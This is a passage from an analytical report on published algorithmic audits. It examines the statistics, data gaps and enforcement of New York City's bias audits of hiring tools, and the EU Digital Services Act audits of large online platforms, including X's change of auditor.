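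The auditor has to do these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal larger disparities, as in a hypothetical example in DCWP's rule, where a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The lowest ratio is 0.82 by sex and 0.58 by race (for white applicants). Among the combined groups, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because 25% of them scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. However, only 12 of the applicants were Asian women, so the 25% represents three people.

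An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary still includes the group's size, its rate and a reason for the exclusion. In the rule's other example, 17 of 2,571 applicants are Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The exclusion makes statistical sense because a ratio that changes this much with one selection is not very informative. It also lets an employer go for years without publishing a ratio for its smallest groups, even if several years of combined data would give a usable one.

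Before using the tool, the employer must post or link to a summary of the results in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex the auditor didn't know. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool, but it doesn't have to publish the full audit. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use a tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, though the employer doesn't have to offer one.

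The law sets no failing score for a bias audit. DCWP tells employers that it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Under this law, a company whose tool had the 0.33 ratio in the culture-fit example could post the table and keep using the tool. Fines are for using a tool without a current audit, failing to post the summary or failing to give notice. They run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

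### The four-fifths rule and its limits

Most readers of these summaries compare the ratios with 0.8 anyway. This threshold comes from 1978 US federal guidelines. Under them, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. In the example with 40 women and 50 men, the ratio is exactly 0.8, so it isn't below the threshold, but it would be with 39 women.

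The four-fifths rule is a screening device, so a ratio of 0.7 is a reason to investigate further. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

A ratio above 0.8 also doesn't rule out a large disparity. If a tool selects 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, but women are four times as likely to be rejected (20% versus 5%). In small samples, chance can easily move a ratio across the 0.8 threshold in either direction.

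The ratio also can't show whether a tool picks good employees. Software that selected people by coin toss would have a ratio close to 1.0 in a large sample. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the test for any screening method under US civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, also writes that the Trump administration is attacking the law's *disparate impact* provisions, which protect workers from practices that create unfair barriers even if nobody intends to discriminate. That matters for Local Law 144, which leaves the consequences of a bad ratio to anti-discrimination law. If federal agencies stop pursuing such cases, more will depend on private lawsuits and on New York's Commission on Human Rights, to which DCWP refers discrimination claims.

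### The first count of published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits the way a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The researchers explain why their count doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use any covered tool, or may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may have sent its notices by email, which the rule allows, or posted its audit on a page that the students didn't find. It may also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have decided to keep a finished audit private. The public can't tell these cases apart, so it can't count the employers that don't comply, only those that say they do. The researchers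 call this *null compliance*.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A posted ratio could serve as evidence in a discrimination case, which can cost far more. No federal body had promised to protect employers that published audits under a local law. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. In the reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law covers them may help explain this high share.

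The law's drafters expected job seekers to use the information, for example by avoiding employers with biased tools. But many employers put their audits and notices in obscure parts of their websites. A job seeker who found an audit couldn't compare the tool's bias with that of the employer's human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' bias.

### A fuller collection

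Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, tried to find every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations and covering tools from 22 vendors. Many reports covered more than one tool or job, so the researchers split the reports into 116 separate audits. Eleven firms conducted the audits, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) accounted for more than half of the reports.

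Finding the audits took six people hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old results. One report disappeared from its website before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the data. As with the US inventories, outsiders can see change over time only if someone other than the publisher keeps the earlier versions.

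The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may not affect hiring decisions in a way the law covers, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies are breaking the law. The follow-up rate is a bit more informative about compliance. The team found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit each year a tool stays in use.

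### Whose applicants the numbers describe

Often, the numbers in an audit on an employer's careers page aren't about that employer's applicants, or a reader can't tell whether they are. A reader will probably assume that they are.

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's past use on real candidates. The rule lets auditors pool these records from several employers, and DCWP adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed any number of its own records or has never used the tool.

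Pooling data from several employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. The auditor combines these records with those of other employers, where the tool selected half of 4,900 men and half of 4,900 women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 49.4% for women, a ratio of 0.99. The employer can post that figure, and readers would never see its own ratio of 0.40, which might have come from a higher cut-off or a different type of job.

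In several cases, different employers posted what looked like the same results. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington include numbers from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor that publicised an audit of its software in 2021. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits with repeated results. The researchers couldn't establish whether the cause was pooling, a shared audit or coincidence. The rule allows pooling, so the repetition doesn't show wrongdoing, but a reader could mistake one analysis for four pieces of evidence.

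Another 16% of reports used *test data*, which the rule allows if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP hasn't defined that phrase, so the auditor decides what it means. DCWP also hasn't set any requirements for the test data. Some of these test-data audits are close to meaningless. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will put roughly equal shares of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios will be near 1.0 even if the real tool rejects every woman. Another audit used test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type of data used in the remaining 9% of reports.

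An employer that uses test data has to explain in its summary why it did so and where the data came from, so a careful reader can identify such an audit, though someone reading quickly might miss it. One audit based only on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear".

### The ratios themselves

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This seems hard to square with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above it, but the two figures count different things. A full audit has about 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

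$$1 - 0.96^{23} \approx 0.61$$

This is only a rough check, because the ratios within a real audit aren't independent and the two studies covered different sets of reports. But it shows that both figures can be true, and that a company could fairly describe the same audit as "96% above the threshold" or as containing a possible sign of discrimination.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. In the other 59%, there was no clear pattern in which group did better, as one might expect if small numbers partly explained the low ratios.

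Over half of the posted audits (53%) contained something a plaintiff's lawyer might use, which weakens the suspicion that employers post only flattering audits. But this figure can't show how bad the unposted audits are.

Auditors didn't all calculate the impact ratio in the same way. Under the rule, the ratio can't exceed 1.00 because the denominator is the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, which combined data in a way that sometimes used a group other than the most selected one as the comparison. This can make a disparity look smaller. If a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 42% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the first group but 0.84 when compared with the second.

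For a few tools, being selected hurts the candidate. HackerRank's plagiarism detector flags suspected cheats, so a group with a low impact ratio is flagged less often. Gerchick and colleagues left such tools out of their analysis of the ratios, but a job seeker who had learned to look for numbers below 0.8 would mistake the groups flagged less often for the disadvantaged ones.

Some information that the law requires was missing. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool. They couldn't identify the auditor in 3.4% or the job in 62%, though the law doesn't require employers to state the job. Audits also rarely identified the version of the tool, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, it was hard to tell whether the software had changed or only the applicants.

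### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The largest gap in the audits is missing data on applicants' race and sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with known data. Applicants often don't have to disclose this information, and DCWP bars auditors from guessing it. Auditors leave applicants with missing data out of the calculations and report only how many there were.

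Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. For a group $a$, let $a_{app}$ be the number of known applicants, $a_{sel}$ the number of those whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose that all the unknown applicants belong to group $a$. The group's selection rate $SR_a$ is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

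$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \;\leq\; SR_a \;\leq\; \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 80 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, a rate of 0.40, and the highest rate for any group is 0.45. The employer reports a ratio of 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. The group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, the group's rate would be 80/250 = 0.32 and its ratio 0.71. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 130/250 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.16. The reported 0.89 is therefore compatible with either a clear breach of the four-fifths rule or this group having the highest selection rate.

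Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The lower bound rests on an extreme assumption, that all applicants whose group is unknown belong to the same group and that the tool rejected every one of them. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely, so the 70% figure is not an estimate of how many results hide discrimination.

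Another calculation uses the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of known applicants, then 10 of the 50 unknown applicants belong to it. Its rate then lies between 80/210 and 90/210, and the ratio stays above 0.8, between 0.85 and 0.95. Under this assumption, the share of lower bounds below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%.

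The 28% is easier to defend as a description of ordinary cases, but people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race, in which case the unknown applicants would differ from the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect this information and concluded that the same-mix assumption probably wouldn't hold either. The choice of assumption can hardly make the figures for the smallest groups reliable. With a handful of known Native Hawaiian applicants, even a modest number of unknown ones means the ratio could be almost anything.

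The employer could easily narrow the bounds a lot by publishing how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected. It knows this number, but the law doesn't require it to publish it. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50. In the worst case for the group, the 30 rejected applicants belong to it and the 20 selected ones don't, so its selection rate is 80/230. In the best case, the reverse is true and the rate is 100/220.

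| What a reader knows or assumes about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| The tool selected 20 of them, groups unknown | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| A fifth belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.85 | 0.95 |

All three rows keep the top group's rate at 0.45, but some of the unknown applicants might belong to that group and change its rate too, so none of these ranges is a strict limit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report results for applicants whose group is unknown and to publish bounds like these.

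Vendors and auditors have sometimes overstated the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't appear to show how many applicants were in each group or whether any were of unknown race or sex. One audit firm declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything. The law sets no pass mark, so the firm was applying its own standard.

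### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. (Their article appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and produced the repeated results described above.) A proper investigation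 might clear some of the 17, but the difference still suggests that DCWP's staff weren't checking very closely. The Comptroller found that they hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with posted audits that Cornell University and the ACLU had published. It therefore checked only companies that had at least partly complied, and left out those that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations would presumably be.

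DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. Applicants usually can't tell that an employer is using a covered tool, let alone that the tool lacks an audit. Those who suspected a violation would have struggled to report it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

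Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

In its reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, given how little the department had looked. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of posted audits with help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined the changes most likely to reach employers that have posted nothing: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations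 without them, and fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The rules don't seem to have changed since. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's web page on the law, still listed only the 2021 law, the 2023 rule and the 2023 answers to common questions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those that Local Law 144 covers, affect employees.

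The department has changed more than the law has. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in the New York labor newspaper The Chief, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and plan their response before DCWP contacts them. No 2026 penalties under Local Law 144 have come to light so far, although the department could have resolved cases without publicity.

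## Published audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an outside audit every year. The auditor has to judge whether a whole platform, such as Facebook or Amazon's store, complies with dozens of legal obligations, which range from publishing a contact address to reducing the platform's risks to public health. This is a much larger task than an audit under New York's hiring law, where an auditor calculates a couple of dozen ratios for one tool. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the DSA and can fine companies that break it.

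### From risk assessment to published audit

The platform begins by assessing its *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. It must consider how its advertising, moderation and *recommender systems* (the software that chooses what each user sees) affect those risks, and then take measures to reduce them. It repeats the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

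The platform then hires and pays an auditor, so this is a commissioned audit, though one with more safeguards than most. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the main ones. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, take a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments, which the invented county's auditor had no right to.

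If the audit finds problems, the platform has a month to write an *audit implementation report*, which describes what it will do about each recommendation. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it will take to comply. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report. It can redact confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full versions.

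The first year's audit reports ran from 109 to 350 pages each and almost 3,000 pages in total, according to Deloitte, an accounting firm that conducted some of the audits.

### How one failure makes the whole opinion negative

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. *Positive* means the platform complies. *Positive with comments* means it complies, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements. *Negative* means it doesn't comply. Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the EU's audit rules define as a high but not absolute level of certainty. An auditor who can't reach that level usually issues a disclaimer of opinion and must explain why.

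The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. In 2024, Apple's App Store complied with 77 of 81 applicable obligations, partly complied with two and failed two. That makes its overall opinion negative, as it would be for a platform that failed all 81.

With so many obligations, almost any platform will fail at least one. By the same calculation as for New York's impact ratios, a platform with 60 conclusions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, has about a 98% chance of a negative overall opinion. Real failures cluster on some platforms, so the true chance is lower, but readers still learn very little from the overall opinion and far more from the conclusions on individual obligations.

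### Results from 2024 to 2026

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly evaluating its own profession's work.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
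| Conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

Zornetta's table of the 2024 results looks more favorable, with no "not compliant" conclusions for 11 of the 19 services. The difference seems to come from how partial compliance is labeled. The audit of Google Play that Google (2025) published describes it as "negative – except for". Of the 1,195 conclusions in Zornetta's table, 89% are "in compliance", 8% "partly compliant" and 3% "not compliant". KPMG's two positive categories also add up to 89%, so KPMG evidently counted partial compliance as negative. Comparing summaries of these audits therefore requires checking how each one classifies partial compliance.

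The improvement from 72% to 79% is hard to interpret. The 2025 figures include four services that had no audit in 2024, one of which, the adult site Stripchat, received a positive conclusion on every audited obligation. The percentages also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so replacing a negative conclusion with no conclusion counts as an improvement. X, formerly Twitter, had nine negative conclusions in 2024 and none in 2025, but in 2025 its auditor reached no conclusion on ten obligations, including two that had received negative conclusions the year before.

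Some results got worse. In 2025, auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion, up from 15%, on whether they promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of any service. This may exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation in the article.

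The third set of reports began to appear in November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that some were still missing on December 1, so there is no comparable count yet. Child safety dominated the reports Scott and Jahangir read. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

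### The stated limits of one audit

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) is the accounting firm BDO's audit of X for August 2024 to June 2025. Its opening pages list several limits that would not appear in a headline result.

X, not BDO, was responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" for X's legal obligations. BDO warned that different acceptable benchmarks could produce "materially different measurements". It also cautioned that a risk assessment "may not account for new or unprecedented events", and that changes in X's services could make its compliance inadequate after the audit. The last warning matters because the Commission later investigated X's AI chatbot, Grok, over sexually explicit images of people who hadn't consented.

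BDO wrote that its report was for X, the Commission and the national regulator, and should not be "used by anyone else". It accepted no responsibility "to anyone other than X". Accountants commonly use such clauses to limit who can sue them. But the law requires the report to be published so that outsiders can read it, and BDO tells those outsiders not to rely on it.

BDO gave a positive conclusion, or a positive one with comments, on only 51 of the 75 requirements it considered. It gave no conclusion on ten because the Commission was investigating them. For the other 14, X reported that no relevant case had come up, so BDO checked only how the process was designed.

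One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. X has tens of millions of European users but reported no such case in ten months. Whether this is plausible depends heavily on the meaning of "frequently", which X was responsible for defining.

BDO's overall opinion on X was negative, although it hadn't reached a negative conclusion on any single obligation. It said the result would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps in what it examined. X had also received a negative overall opinion the year before, from a different auditor that had found failures. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem as BDO but gave no overall opinion.

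### Criteria from the company

X's auditor was following common practice when it let the company interpret the law. Holznagel reviewed most of the first reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (June 2025) and expected auditors to explain what each obligation requires. EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

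This approach can miss a failure that an ordinary user would notice. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what a user wants. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram switched users who chose this feed back to the profiled one. EY didn't mention the problem. A setting that keeps switching itself off will pass if the criterion is only that the option exists.

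The EU's audit rules are partly to blame because they direct auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as applying only to measurements, not to what the law means, but the wording is ambiguous. Zornetta notes that large audit firms themselves objected during the 2023 consultation, warning that leaving the criteria to auditors would make reports harder to compare and might undermine auditors' independence.

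Official guidance can give readers a standard that the company didn't write. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies used them as a comparison in their 2026 reports. A company can still falsely claim to meet the guidelines.

### What the auditors tested

Holznagel complained that auditors did little testing, while Zornetta found that *substantive testing* was the most common approach, but they mean different things by testing. In an accountant's substantive test, the auditor checks a sample of records or outcomes, such as 50 moderation decisions, to see whether each user got an explanation. Holznagel wanted auditors to use the platform on a phone, try to get around its protections, and send in large numbers of reports to see how it responded. He found little evidence of that. For one obligation, EY wrote that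 it had inspected "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that a receipt went out. A reader can't tell whether EY tried other types of content or other routes through the tool.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same legal duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 2024. EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

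| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed recommends content | Compared outputs before and after a change | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Couldn't confirm that changes worked throughout the period |
| No ads to minors based on profiling | "Validated with reasonable accuracy" that it sorts minors from adults, with no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Age checks not assessed because of an investigation |
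| No ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Advertisers can't select it | Advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | A filter blocks certain keywords |

None of the checks in the last row can rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube got positive ones for claims without supporting figures. If that pattern is common, a negative conclusion may partly reflect a more candid auditor. They studied only four reports and a few duties, and left out the audit of X, which was the most critical. They also worked from public versions, so the confidential ones may contain the missing figures.

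They propose that auditors create automated accounts that behave like different kinds of users and record what the platform shows them. An auditor could run accounts for a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same interests and compare the ads. This would test the platform's behaviour without relying on its own descriptions, which can be wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

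### No opinion on how the algorithms work

Most readers would probably want an auditor to examine recommender systems. In its YouTube audit, EY wrote that algorithms may contain their programmers' biases and may not work as intended. It therefore gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's audit of TikTok and in Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn.

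EY reviewed YouTube's code and documentation and confirmed that the main factors in the recommender system matched those on YouTube's public information page. This finding is useful but narrow, because an accurate list of factors doesn't show whether the system recommends one video about self-harm after another to a depressed teenager.

KPMG found that negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024 to zero in 2025. This finding also needs caution, because the obligations in that category are to explain the main factors behind recommendations and offer users certain choices. A platform could meet them while its recommender system still promotes dangerous content.

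Any such harm should come up in the risk assessment, but the first auditors mostly checked how platforms carried out the assessment, not what it concluded. Albert gives an example in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, a December 2025 review. A platform must assess a new feature's risks in advance if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do so, but none identified a feature that should already have been assessed. To identify one, they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

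### Why auditors gave no conclusion on investigated duties

In the first year, auditors gave no conclusion on 53 obligations across four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was investigating them. Facebook's audit had 14 of these gaps, in areas such as complaints, deceptive design and the protection of minors. Auditors reached no conclusion in another 57 cases, often because the platform's records were too poor.

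The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to take this approach in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the underlying worry is liability, since an auditor who passes a platform may look negligent if the Commission then fines it.

Holznagel argues that the law has no exception for obligations under investigation. EY reported that the platforms had cooperated fully, so the auditors couldn't blame a lack of access. Confidentiality doesn't justify skipping the work either, only redacting the report.

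The auditors' reason is weak, because an audit opinion describes what the auditor's evidence shows, and somebody else might always have more. They could reasonably have run the tests, reported the results and added that the Commission may know more, as FTI roughly did at X in 2024. Their reason is stronger for obligations such as reducing systemic risk, where nobody has settled what compliance means and the Commission's decision may define it. But that doesn't explain why they also skipped checking concrete duties, such as telling people what happened to the reports they submitted.

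Albert and Holznagel both point out that these gaps occur where scrutiny is most needed. A long investigation followed by years of appeals could leave an obligation unaudited for most of a decade.

### What the reports did reveal

Despite these problems, the audits made public many facts that companies had kept to themselves. According to its audit, Facebook interprets the duty to handle complaints in a "timely" way as meaning within 72 hours. Facebook starts suspending people for frequently posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for only 24 hours in the region concerned. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. The DSA doesn't define "frequently", so without the audit, outsiders would have had nothing specific to object to.

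Some auditors found reporting failures. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to the clothing retailer's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's public transparency report. EY found that for 14% of moderation decisions, YouTube missed its own four-day deadline for sending an explanation to the EU's public database. Booking.com hadn't sent some of these explanations because it introduced the function for sending them in stages over eight months.

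These findings suggest that the audits work best when auditors can check a number, such as how many submissions were late. Two organizations should get the same count even if they disagree about whether YouTube is bad for teenagers.

### X replaces its auditor

The most critical audit of the first year was FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). It covered X, which the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. FTI treated such investigations differently from the large accounting firms that produced 17 of the first 19 audits.

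FTI found that X seemed to treat accounts with many followers or a verified badge differently from ordinary ones. It gave X a negative conclusion on protecting minors because X accepted whatever age a user entered unless it had contrary evidence. FTI was also the only first-year auditor to give negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. Among other criticisms, it noted that X had listed its policy of leaving up some borderline posts but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risks.

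In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted some of the smaller recommendations. It fixed a faulty contact page, agreed to explain users' options for redress more clearly, and promised to publish the grounds for complaints.

X refused to redo its assessment of systemic risks. It argued that it should wait because the law was uncertain and the findings of its auditor, FTI, might conflict with the European Commission's eventual decision. X also rejected stronger age checks because, it said, the technical standard FTI had suggested could involve collecting extra personal data, which the Digital Services Act says platforms don't have to do. The objection to age checks has some substance, but the argument for waiting would let any company under investigation postpone improvements until the investigation ends, even if both the auditor and the regulator suspect a problem.

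X then hired BDO, which followed its industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on systemic risks in September 2025.

Albert asks whether the system already suffers from audit capture. The sequence is what one would fear when clients can replace their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat also could, but it doesn't prove X's motive. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require periodic changes. AliExpress, the only other service to change that year, seems to have moved from KPMG to FTI, the firm that X had just dropped. As a result of X's change, the 2025 report contained nothing on whether X had fixed the failures in its risk assessment.

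FTI's audit also had flaws. It found X fully compliant with the duty to send its moderation decisions to the EU database, but Zornetta points out that X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms while its database entries listed no use of automation. Simply comparing the two public sources would have exposed the mismatch.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

The Commission's enforcement offers a partial check on the auditors. The table compares its findings with what auditors had concluded about the same duties.

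| Service and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI: compliant (2024). BDO: none (2025) | Breach, part of a €120 million fine in December 2025 |
| X: public archive of advertisements | BDO: none (2025) | Breach, part of the same fine |
| X: no deceptive design | BDO: none (2025) | Breach over the "verified" checkmark, part of the same fine |
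| X: assessing and reducing systemic risks | FTI: negative (2024). BDO: none (2025) | Still under investigation at the time of the fine |
| AliExpress: assessing and reducing systemic risks | KPMG: none (2024) | Preliminary finding of breach in June 2025 over illegal products; later a €550 million fine related to such products |
| Facebook and Instagram: reporting illegal content, complaints, deceptive design, researchers' access | EY: none (2024) | Preliminary findings of breach in October 2025 |
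| Temu: assessing systemic risks | No audit published by December 2025 | Preliminary finding of breach in July 2025 |

A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the final decision, and it can challenge a fine in court. Temu, an online marketplace, came under the strictest rules in May 2024.

The auditors gave no view on most of these duties. Facebook's 2024 audit contained no conclusion on whether Facebook handled complaints properly, and the Commission then reached a preliminary view that it didn't. Only one auditor, FTI, had found a platform compliant with a duty that later contributed to a fine, and FTI was the strictest of the group. According to Zornetta, it had relied on a review of X's internal processes to conclude that researchers could get the data. FTI might have reached a different conclusion if it had asked a few researchers whose applications X had rejected.

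The comparison can't show how accurate the auditors usually are. They gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating, so most cases in which it later found a breach had no audit opinion to compare. A fairer test would count how often the Commission later disagreed with conclusions that auditors gave before any investigation began. Even that test would be slow, because few investigations have concluded. KPMG counted only three by early 2026, and two of them ended in binding commitments from the company instead of a fine.

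The Commission could get evidence sooner by having a second team repeat a sample of audit tests, much as engineers re-checked the factory readings in Gujarat. It could also state that auditors must test obligations under investigation. Albert says the Commission had not addressed this by December 2025. Auditors and their critics can use the Commission's December 2026 call for evidence to ask for clearer rules.

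## What auditors and assessors report about their work

Published audits, such as those of platforms in the EU, describe little of what happened between the auditor and the client, so researchers have had to ask auditors about it.

### Who took part

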